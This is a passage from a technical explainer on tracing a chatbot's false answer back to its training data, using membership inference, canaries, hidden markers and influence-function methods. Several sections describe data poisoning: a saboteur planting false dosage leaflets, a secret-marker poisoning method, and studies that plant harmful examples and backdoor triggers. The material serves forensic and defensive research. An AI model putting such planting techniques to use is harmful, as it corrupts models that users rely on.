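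An investigator could easily make this mistake with dolvarine by comparing the suspected leaflet with leaflets published after the model's cut-off. The newer ones might follow a revised template or mention new brand names, which alone would make them harder for the model to predict. An easy safeguard is to test whether a classifier that only counts words can distinguish the old leaflets from the new ones without the model. If it can, a difference in the model's losses is weak evidence that the old leaflets were in the training data.

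### Why a membership test is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better comparison sets can't fully solve the problem. To accuse a developer of using the leaflet, the investigator has to show that the same result would be unlikely if the developer had used the same data without the leaflet. The investigator can't measure that false positive rate, because doing so means training new models on the rest of the data, which are secret.

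A false positive rate of zero on other documents doesn't rule out a false positive on the leaflet. This particular model might happen to predict the leaflet well without having trained on it, but predict every comparison document poorly, in which case the test would wrongly flag only the leaflet.

Unpublished drafts are a possible substitute, on the theory that the author could just as well have published any of them. But a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and completeness, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne instead. Even a model that had never trained on the novels would assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use that name.

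Bixonimania is a real case of the same difficulty. A recent model might predict the text of the fake papers well because it trained on news stories about the hoax, even if the papers were never in its training data.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag documents that closely resemble a training document as training documents too. An accused developer could discredit an auditor by showing that the test also flags similar documents that were certainly not in the training data. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar documents that the model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them it was trained on.

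If forty websites carry the same false leaflet, the investigator may not need to know which copy the developer collected. But a saboteur's leaflet could differ from the genuine one only in giving the dose as "200" instead of "20". A model trained only on the genuine leaflet would have a low loss on nearly every word of the false one, so a test on the whole text could wrongly flag the false leaflet as training data. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "20" and "200" where the dose appears would avoid that error, but it would only confirm that the model favours the false dose, which the investigator already knows from its answers.

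### Pooled documents, canaries and hidden markers

One response to these results is to test many documents together. Suppose members score only 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. With 20 documents of each kind, the expected difference is 0.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 of each kind, it is 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 1% of the time.

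*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a procedure that combines the scores from many membership tests, using part of the data to learn how much weight to give each, and then compares the suspected documents with a held-out set. On a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, 1,000 data points were enough to distinguish training data from validation data, with p-values always below 0.1. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the model had trained on neither set, so a value near 0.1 would be weak evidence for an accusation.

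*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the idea to single documents by pooling the scores of their passages. It uses 1,000 passages known to be in the training data and 1,000 known to be absent to learn how to combine the scores. An investigator is unlikely to have such passages when the training data are closed. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes membership as nearly undetectable for one item but much easier to detect when items are pooled.

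Pooling makes any small difference easier to detect, including one caused by a mismatch in date or style. A saboteur's several hundred leaflets would be a large enough set, but the investigator would also need comparable leaflets that never went online. If the saboteur generated the leaflets with a program and the investigator recovered it, running the program again might produce comparable ones.

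Canaries provide the comparison set in advance. A canary is a random string that the owner adds to a document before publishing it, for example as hidden text in a web page. The owner draws it from a known list of N possible strings. Later, the investigator ranks all N by the model's loss and concludes that the page was in the training data if the real canary is among the k lowest. Zhang and colleagues prove that

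false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

If the model wasn't trained on the canary, each string on the list is equally likely to be the real one. With 1,000 possible strings, a test that requires the canary to have the lowest loss therefore has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The proof requires that the canary be chosen at random and not influence what anyone else writes. If another site copies the page with its hidden text, a match could come from the copy. The bound doesn't limit how many training documents the test misses, so a canary that ranks in the middle of the list doesn't show that the page was absent from the training data.

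Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark a text by slightly favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list, then check whether the model shows the same preference. Or an investigator can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. But Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model can complete a passage that has no exact copy in its training data. So a reproduced leaflet is strong evidence that the leaflet or something very like it was in the data, but weaker evidence that a particular page was.

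Developers can filter out visible canaries or stop a model from repeating training text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) avoid both measures by using an indirect marker. The owner of a dataset invents a secret prompt and a secret response made of random tokens, and publishes neither. A program then constructs other texts that change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. The owner adds these texts to the dataset, and a model trained on them learns to give the secret response to the secret prompt.

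To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response appear among the model's top 20 predictions at each position. In a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being in the top 20. Two or more hits in a five-token response would happen by chance less than twice in a million tries. Anyone can calculate this false detection rate without retraining the model or collecting comparison documents.

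Bouaziz and colleagues tested the method on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, which are much smaller than commercial models. They detected the secret in the largest model with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵ when marker texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. To use the method, the owner needs access to the model's top predictions, which some commercial services provide, and has to know the target model's tokenizer and architecture when making the texts.

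The marker that Bouaziz and colleagues planted is itself a form of data poisoning, and no document contains the behaviour it creates. Searching a corpus for a false claim and finding nothing therefore can't completely rule out deliberate planting, although they planted random tokens rather than a believable false dose.

### Testing a suspected leaflet

A suspected source rarely contains a canary. People who write medical leaflets don't usually think to add one for tracing errors years later, and saboteurs have good reason not to. The investigator therefore usually has to rely on the weaker tests, which become useful when the text appears many times in the training data.

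In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repetition by inserting texts into the training data of their own models. They chose at random how many copies of each text to insert and used the texts with no copies as non-members. The table gives the best AUC from four tests that need little compute, run on a model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
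|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A leaflet might be easy to detect if it were copied across dozens of drug-information sites, but a single copy would be nearly undetectable. The numbers don't apply directly to a commercial model, because Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies is harder to detect in a larger corpus. If only the proportion mattered, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 1,920 copies in 15 trillion, the amount of text used to train Meta's Llama 3. But larger models memorise more, so the number of copies needed could be lower.

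The test result also depends on when the model processed the document. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them. Texts inserted during the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread over the whole run. A negative result therefore does little to rule out that the model processed a document early in training.

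Fine-tuning data are much easier to test, because a fine-tuned model often goes through a small dataset several times and the original model may be available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a method that measures whether fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct token in places where the fine-tuned model still predicts the wrong one. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method reached an AUC of 0.98 and found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, against 17.5% for the best earlier method. If the hospital's supplier built its chatbot by fine-tuning an open model, the investigator could use this method to check a suspected set of ward notes. The comparison documents would still have to match the ward notes in date and style.

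A model can also learn a claim without memorising any one document that contains it. Wei and colleagues trained some models on differently worded versions of each invented biography, and those models could supply the personal details when asked in new ways. A chatbot could learn the 200 mg dose in the same way from forty differently worded leaflets, and a membership test on any one of them could still come back negative.

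Neither a positive test nor a match in a corpus search shows that the document caused the answer. Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily they could identify a document as training data and how readily the model would reproduce it. Of the 713 training documents they correctly identified among their top 1,000, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

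## Calculate which training examples influenced the answer

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, so an investigator can use them to find out whether a suspect leaflet affected the chatbot's answer. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from statistics and estimates how an answer would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. The investigator needs the model's weights and the text of the candidate documents, so the developer or someone studying an open model has to do this work.

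### From a document's weight to the answer's probability

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the standard derivation. Suppose a developer trains on N documents and finds the weights θ that give the lowest average loss:

J(θ) = (1 ÷ N) × sum of L(document, θ)

The first step is to give one leaflet, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead of J(θ). An ε of 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the leaflet, and an ε of −1/N amounts to deleting the leaflet.

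Next comes the shift in the best-fitting weights. At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases. When ε rises, the two terms no longer cancel, and θ has to move until they do. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

H × (shift in θ per unit of ε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so shift = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

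H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry measures how much the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves.

The last step converts the shift in the weights into a change in the answer. Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to "200 mg". Multiplying each entry of its gradient by the shift in the matching weight, and adding the results, gives

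influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The negative of the leaflet's loss gradient is the direction in which the weights would move to predict the leaflet better. The answer's gradient is the direction that makes "200 mg" more probable. If the two directions are similar, the influence is positive, and extra copies of the leaflet would make the false dose more likely. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. One leaflet can hardly change a combination of weights that many other documents constrain tightly, but the same gradient changes a combination much more if the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

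The investigator's choice of f affects the result. A correct leaflet may also raise the probability of "200 mg" a little, because it teaches the model that a dose in milligrams comes next. Using log p(200 mg) − log p(20 mg), the kind of preference that Churina and colleagues measured, cancels much of the effect common to both doses and focuses the calculation on the error.

The formula estimates the effect of adding a copy of a document to the training data, so it also gives scores to documents the model never trained on. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the model trained on the document.

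### A model that fits the mean

The calculation is easy to check on a model with a single weight θ that always gives θ as its answer. If its loss on a document that states a dose of x is ½(θ − x)², training loss is lowest when θ is the average of the stated doses. The loss gradient is θ − x, the Hessian is 1, and the answer's gradient is also 1.

Suppose nine documents give a value as 10, one gives it as 20, and the model answers with the average, 11. The odd document has a loss gradient of 11 − 20 = −9, so its influence is +9, and deleting it should change the answer by −9 ÷ 10 = −0.9. This estimate is close to the true change of −1.0, since the other nine documents average 10.

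Now suppose five documents give the answer as 10 and five give it as 20. The model answers 15, and each document that gives 20 has an influence of +5. The predicted change from deleting one of these is −0.5, so the five predictions add up to −2.5. But deleting all five takes the answer from 15 to 10, a change of −5. The sum is half the true effect because each prediction is for deleting one document while the other four remain. Each deletion changes the answer more than the one before, and the last changes it by −1.67.

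Adding up the predicted effects of deleting each document can greatly underestimate the effect of deleting them all, which could badly mislead someone investigating planted duplicates. Suppose forty leaflets falsely give the maximum dose of dolvarine as 200 mg, three give 20 mg, and a model assigns each dose a probability equal to its share of the leaflets. The model gives 200 mg a probability of 93%. Deleting one false leaflet is predicted to lower that probability by 0.16 percentage points, and forty such predictions add up to 6.5 points. Deleting all forty would in fact lower it by 93 points, to zero. In this model, the sum always equals the true change multiplied by the share of documents left after the deletion, which here is 3/43.

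The more thoroughly the model has learned the false dose, the smaller the loss gradient of every leaflet that states it. Each of a successful saboteur's leaflets can therefore have a tiny influence score. An investigator should group near-identical documents before ranking them, compare the groups' totals, and treat each total as a probable underestimate.

Experiments on real datasets fit this pattern. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that the predicted effects of removing groups ranked in nearly the same order as the actual effects, with correlations of 0.8 to 1.0, but tended to be too small. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) added a correction for interactions within the group. In a small classification test, the correction helped most when more than a third of the training data was removed.

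### Networks that never reach a minimum

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights. Developers stop well before that point to save money and avoid overfitting. A network with billions of weights also has many equally good solutions. The Hessian may therefore have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Either way, the formula has no clear meaning.

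To get a usable number, researchers replace H with the related Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which has no negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to each entry on its diagonal. Damping stops flat directions from dominating the result. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, the inverse multiplies the gradient in that direction by 10,000, but with λ = 0.1 it multiplies it by about 10.

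These changes also alter what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the new version approximates the solution to a different problem, the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the finished model, it looks for the weights that minimise

average change in outputs on the training data + ε × loss on the leaflet + (λ ÷ 2) × squared distance from the trained weights

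When ε is negative, this means making the finished model worse at predicting the leaflet while changing everything else as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this problem rather than an approximation to the original one.

The investigator wanted to know what the chatbot would say if the leaflet had never been in the training data, which is not the question the method answers. A leaflet processed early might have affected how the model learned from thousands of later documents, and a small adjustment to the finished model can't undo that. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss large reorganisations of this kind, and they did not test how well the substitute problem matches what happens in training.

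When a study calls its influence scores accurate, readers may therefore want to check what it compared them with. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, extends the substitute problem to groups of documents and compares its estimates with the full solution to that problem, not with retrained models. Close agreement shows that the method solves the substitute problem accurately, but it doesn't show whether deleting the documents before training would have had the predicted effect.

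### Approximating the inverse Hessian

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take 128 million terabytes, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. A program can reduce the work by first multiplying the answer's gradient by the inverse Hessian, then comparing the result with every document's gradient, so that it uses the Hessian only once per answer. Earlier researchers estimated that product by repeated approximation, which could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest model anyone had analysed this way before 2023 was an image model with 300 million weights.

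A second obstacle is computing and storing the documents' gradients. Computing one for every training document takes about as much work as a full pass through the training data. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) say in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that such a pass often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. Storing the gradients is also hard, because each one takes up 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model.

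Grosse and colleagues made the Hessian manageable with a method called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers, so the Hessian splits into one block per layer. Within a layer, each gradient is built from the numbers entering the layer and the loss gradients at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as independent, so it can replace the block with a product of two much smaller tables. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and a block of 280 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 16.8 million entries each. The method then finds the main directions of the small tables and measures how much the gradients actually vary along each one, which corrects part of the approximation error.

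The tables can be reused for every later answer once they are fitted. Grosse and colleagues used them on models with up to 52 billion weights, though they analysed only one type of layer and could search only a fraction of the training data. To compute fewer gradients, they processed dozens of answers together and in some searches considered only documents that shared distinctive words with the question and answer. Such a filter has the same weakness as keyword search, since it may exclude a reworded leaflet. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) instead applied EK-FAC to a random sample of 5 million pretraining documents, for models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Random sampling avoids the filter's bias, but a sample of that size from billions of documents would probably miss all forty false leaflets.

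### Compressing the gradients

A random projection shortens a gradient from billions of numbers to a few thousand. The program multiplies the gradient by a table of random numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It can then save the short versions and work with a much smaller Hessian.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined this with a second simplification. Close to its trained weights, a network behaves roughly like logistic regression, a simple statistical model for which good influence formulas have existed for decades, with each document's gradient acting as its input data. Their score is

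scores = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ is the short gradient of the answer, Φ stacks the short gradients of all the training examples, and Q gives more weight to examples that the model still predicts poorly. The small table ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. Park and colleagues average the calculation over several trained models, which is affordable only for small ones, and their largest language model had 300 million weights.

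The size of the table of random numbers is a problem for larger models. Shortening a gradient from 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 would require a 128-terabyte table. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids this by using the same structure as EK-FAC. It separately shortens the numbers entering each layer and the gradients leaving it, then combines the short versions, so it never has to build the full gradient. Its tables take about 1 gigabyte.

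"What is Your Data Worth to GPT?" tests LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text, which took 3.5 terabytes of storage. The paper estimates that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on one high-end chip to compare 256 answers with that text. At the speeds it reports, LoGra would need about 59 hours to prepare the text and less than two hours for the comparison. The paper assumes that most of the text was in Llama 3's training data but could not confirm this, so some of the top-ranked documents may be ones the model never trained on.

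Storage then limits how much of a corpus an investigator can cover. At LoGra's rate, storing gradients for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take about 52,500 terabytes. Newer methods compress gradients further. *LoRIF* (2026) stores each shortened gradient as a product of smaller pieces, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) credits LoRIF with extending gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) shrinks each example's gradient for an 8-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to less than 16 kilobytes.

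All gradient methods can give high scores to irrelevant documents with very large gradients, such as pages of garbled text. Choe and colleagues found that these outliers often ranked highest, so they scaled down each document's score according to its influence on itself.

### Sampling nearby weights

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do without the Hessian. Their program makes many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring versions that keep the training loss low. For each version it records the loss on every candidate document and on the answer. If the versions that predict the leaflet better also tend to make "200 mg" more probable, the leaflet and the answer depend on the same features of the weights. The score is

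influence = −covariance(loss on the document, quantity of interest)

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the model that fits the mean, with nine documents with the value 10 and one with 20, the sampled values of θ have a variance of 1/10. The covariance between the loss on the document with 20 and the answer is −9 × 1/10 = −0.9, so deleting that document should change the answer by −0.9, which matches the inverse Hessian estimate.

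This method can also compare individual tokens. An investigator could check whether the "200" in the leaflet is linked to the "200" in the answer, or whether the score comes mostly from standard phrases about tablets and meals. Kreer and colleagues compared tokens this way in a model with 2.8 billion weights and found links between words and their translations, and between numerals and their spelled-out forms.

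However, the program has to run every sampled version of the model on every candidate document. In a test with 2,000 versions, 400 documents and 18 question-answer pairs, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. But with 5 million documents, 2,000 versions would require 10 billion runs, so the method suits a short list of suspect documents. Its accuracy also depends on sampling settings that nobody yet knows how to choose well for language models.

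### Following the training run

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, starts from what happens when a model processes a document. A training step moves the weights against the document's loss gradient by an amount set by the learning rate. To a first approximation, the step lowers the loss on the answer by

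learning rate × (gradient of the answer's loss · gradient of the document's loss)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With two weights, gradients of (3, −1) and (2, 4) give 6 − 4 = 2, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the step lowers the answer's loss by 0.02. The document's total influence is the sum of these reductions over every step that used it, and calculating it doesn't require a Hessian.

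Few developers save the weights at every step, so the practical version calculates the product only at saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this can make the estimate less accurate. One advantage, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), is that the checkpoint version gives identical documents the same score, while a step-by-step trace scores them differently depending on when the model processed them.

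Early checkpoints are useful for tracing a falsehood that the model has learned well. By the end of training, the false leaflets may have almost no loss gradient left, but a checkpoint from before the model learned to answer 200 mg would still show how strongly they pushed it toward that answer. An investigator who uses only the last checkpoint loses this information. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes using only the last checkpoint as common practice because each extra one adds a lot of work. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included a simple comparison of final gradients in a test on a model with 560 million weights.

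*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) replaces these approximations with an exact calculation. Each training step turns one set of model weights into the next, and the program works backwards through these steps from the answer. At each step, it calculates how counting each document in that batch more heavily would have changed the answer. A document's influence is the sum of these effects. The calculation needs the model weights from every step, but storing them all would take too much space. The program instead saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the training between them when it needs the weights in the middle (*GUILD*, 2026).

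Retraining with a different random start or document order gives a different model, and most attribution methods predict only the average outcome across such models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the start and the order, so their calculation predicts what this particular chatbot would have said with different training data, which is usually what an investigation needs to establish.

In practice, the method also takes three to five times as much computation for each answer as training the model did, which rules it out for the pretraining of a commercial chatbot. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand ward notes is more realistic. The largest test so far involved fine-tuning a small set of added parameters in a model with 2 billion parameters. The method also requires the result of training to change smoothly as the weight given to each document changes, and many standard training procedures fail this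 condition. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the calculation there, but documents used in those first steps then get no score.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of answers. An investigator who wants the combined influence on forty ward-note requests can therefore add up the forty log-probabilities and run a single pass. Separate scores for each request would take forty passes, or fewer with the approximations that Chen and colleagues tested on a model with 92 million weights.

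Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction, so for the model with five documents saying 10 and five saying 20, MAGIC would also predict a change of −2.5 instead of −5. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed a random 1% of the training data and became less accurate as they removed more.

| Method | Main cost | Largest language model tested | Tested by |
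|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fitting the tables once, then recomputing document gradients for each batch of answers | 52 billion weights | Grosse and colleagues |
| TRAK | Gradients from several trained models | 300 million | Park and colleagues |
| LoGra | 3.5 terabytes of storage per billion tokens | 8 billion | Choe and colleagues |
| Bayesian influence | Thousands of runs on every candidate document | 2.8 billion | Kreer and colleagues |
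| Gradient products, as in TracIn | One gradient per document at each checkpoint | 560 million, with final weights only | Bao and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, per answer | 2 billion, fine-tuning only | Ilyas and Engstrom |

### Tracing an answer back through fine-tuning

A chatbot has been fine-tuned, but it probably learned most of its facts in pretraining, and the basic formula covers only one stage of training. Grosse and colleagues analysed pretrained models even when the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant. An investigator could also calculate every gradient at the fine-tuned weights, but that treats the leaflet as if the model had trained on it at the end.

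Bao and colleagues link the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where pretraining left them. In their version, fine-tuning minimises

fine-tuning loss + (α ÷ 2) × squared distance from the pretrained weights

Extra weight on a pretraining leaflet shifts the pretrained weights, as in the basic derivation. The distance term then pulls the fine-tuned weights in the same direction, while the fine-tuning data resist. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of documents, the result is

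influence = −(answer's gradient)ᵀ (H_fine-tuning + αI)⁻¹ (H_pretraining)⁻¹ (leaflet's loss gradient)

The program calculates the answer's gradient at the fine-tuned weights and the leaflet's gradient at the pretrained weights. I is the identity matrix, so α acts like damping. When the damping is large, the formula becomes little more than a comparison of the two gradients. Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC to approximate both Hessians.

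The formula assumes that the fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained weights. In the two pairs of models tested, the distance between them was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. This supports the assumption for light fine-tuning, but continued training on a large medical corpus, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could move the weights much further. The formula also requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a hospital's supplier may not have kept.

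The largest model that Bao and colleagues tried was Dolly, with 3 billion weights. When asked where fortune cookies originated, it wrongly answered China. The researchers used text similarity to pick candidate articles from the Wikipedia part of Dolly's pretraining data, then ranked them by influence. The top-ranked article stated that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century.

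The most influential document therefore contradicted the answer. It also mentioned that Chinese restaurants in Western countries often serve the cookies, and the model may have learned that association but not the cookies' origin. Similarly, if the top-ranked leaflets for dolvarine described a 200 mg pack and a 20 mg limit, that would point to confabulation.

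## Judge how far influence scores can be trusted on large models

The article on fortune cookies may have pushed Dolly towards its wrong answer, or the method may have ranked the wrong article first. The ranking alone can't show which, so an investigator needs to know how well influence scores perform in tests where researchers already know the right answer. The results of those tests depend heavily on what the researchers count as right.

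### How researchers score attribution methods

The most direct check on an influence score is to delete documents and retrain. Doing this for one document at a time takes a separate training run for each. The linear datamodelling score uses random subsets of the data instead. For each subset, researchers add up the influence scores of the documents in it to predict how probable the answer will be. They then train a model on the subset, measure the actual probability, and compare the two orderings:

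rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of subsets. If a method ranks five subsets correctly except for swapping the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, whereas a useless method would score about zero.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, that even this shortcut requires hundreds of training runs, so researchers have used it only on smaller models. The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics chips.

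Planting examples takes less compute because researchers train only one model. They mix known bad examples into its fine-tuning set and, once the model misbehaves, count how many of the method's top-ranked examples they planted. This count is based on the assumption that all the planted examples, and no others, caused the behaviour.

Researchers who study factual answers often test instead whether the method finds documents that state the answer. They usually report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the first such document, averaged over all the answers tested. If that document ranks first for one answer, second for another and fourth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58. This test relies on the assumption that a model learns a fact from documents that state it, which is part of what the investigator is trying to find out.

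The same ranking can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Suppose forty leaflets give 200 mg as the maximum dose of dolvarine. Retraining the chatbot without one of them barely changes its answer, because the other thirty-nine remain. Retraining it without the only page that describes a 200 mg pack might change the answer more. A method that ranked this page above every leaflet would then agree well with single-document retraining but do badly at finding documents that state the dose.

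### Evidence that influence functions fail

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tested two approximations of the influence function, LiSSA and DataInf, and a comparison of gradients without a Hessian. They also tested representation similarity, which uses no gradients and ranks training examples by how closely the model's hidden states on them resemble its hidden states on the answer.

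In one task, 20 examples of harmful requests with compliant responses were planted among harmless examples. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for a harmful answer from Llama 2 was one of the 20.

| Harmful share of the fine-tuning set | Gradients only | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
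| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, a random pick would be right 8% of the time, so all three gradient methods did worse than guessing. On Mistral they were right 10% to 21% of the time. Representation similarity still ranked many of the harmful examples outside its top 20, which contained 51% of them on Llama 2 and only 16% on Mistral.

Another task was to trace an answer to training examples of the same class. For sentences expressing one of five emotions, the gradient methods succeeded 27% to 33% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 88.5% for representation similarity. For ten kinds of arithmetic problem, every method scored at least 98%. In the last task, the researchers planted backdoors. The gradient methods found an example with the right trigger 72% to 82% of the time when there was one trigger, but only 16% to 43% when there were five. Representation similarity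 did so at least 95% of the time in both cases.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for these failures. One is that the approximations lose the information in the Hessian. A fine-tuned model's loss curves in only a few directions, and they argue that damping then makes applying the inverse Hessian almost the same as multiplying every gradient by a constant. The near-identical results for LiSSA and plain gradients fit this explanation. But the argument holds only where the loss is flat. If the curvature in some direction is 10 and the damping is 0.1, the correct multiplier is about 0.1, but the flat approximation gives 10. Training gradients tend to point in the curved directions, so a better approximation could still help. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used.

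Another reason is that the formula assumes fine-tuning has converged, but nobody knows when it has. The accuracy of the gradient methods rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but its rate of harmful responses changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 points with the harmful data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an influence function also takes into account the direction of the shift. It multiplies the shift in the weights by the answer's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

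The emotion test also favours representation similarity because it counts examples of the same class as the right answer. The harmful-data test has less of this problem. Training on the harmless examples alone left Llama 2's rate of harmful responses at 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change. The results are good evidence against these approximations on LoRA fine-tuning, but they don't show how well other methods work or how any method performs on pretraining data.

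One possible fix is to choose layers more carefully. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, note that Li and colleagues averaged influence over all layers, which lets a few large values dominate. Suppose a false leaflet scores 3, 3 and 3 in three layers, and a page of garbled text scores 1, 1 and 10. The garbled page has the higher average, although the leaflet scores higher in two of the three layers. Vitel and Chhabra instead rank the examples within each layer and add up the ranks, or let each layer vote.

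They tested this by adding noise to eight language-classification datasets, removing the 30% of examples with the lowest influence, and retraining, with ten random seeds for each setting. The models ranged from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. The middle attention layers worked better than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended, and combining scores by ranking or voting often worked better than averaging them. Removing noisy examples from a classification dataset differs considerably from finding the source of one false sentence, so the improvement may not carry over.

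### Better results on planted falsehoods

Li, Zhao and colleagues, who reported the negative result, then proposed a replacement in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). Their method, RepT, traces how a model's hidden states would need to change, instead of its weights. It builds a signature for each training example from two lists of numbers. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which gives the direction that state would have to move to produce the response. RepT builds the same kind of signature for the bad answer and ranks the training examples by how similar their signatures are to it.

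One of their tests resembles the dolvarine case. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 900 ordinary examples and 100 with a false fact. In one dataset, the false examples replaced silver (Ag) with sodium (Na), and in another they replaced Canada with Korea. The models then repeated the error on 78% to 87% of related questions. Of RepT's top 100 examples, 88% to 98% were planted, compared with 28% to 43% for a standard influence function and 10% for a random choice. The influence function did much better in its top ten, where 60% to 98% of the examples were planted.

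RepT also found planted harmful examples and backdoor examples almost perfectly, in sets of 5,000 examples where 5% were planted. On the backdoor test, the influence function did no better than chance. RepT's precision in its top 100 was still 98.5% on a model with 70 billion weights. Like Kreer and colleagues' method, RepT can score individual tokens, and in one example it highlighted the "Na" in a false training sentence.

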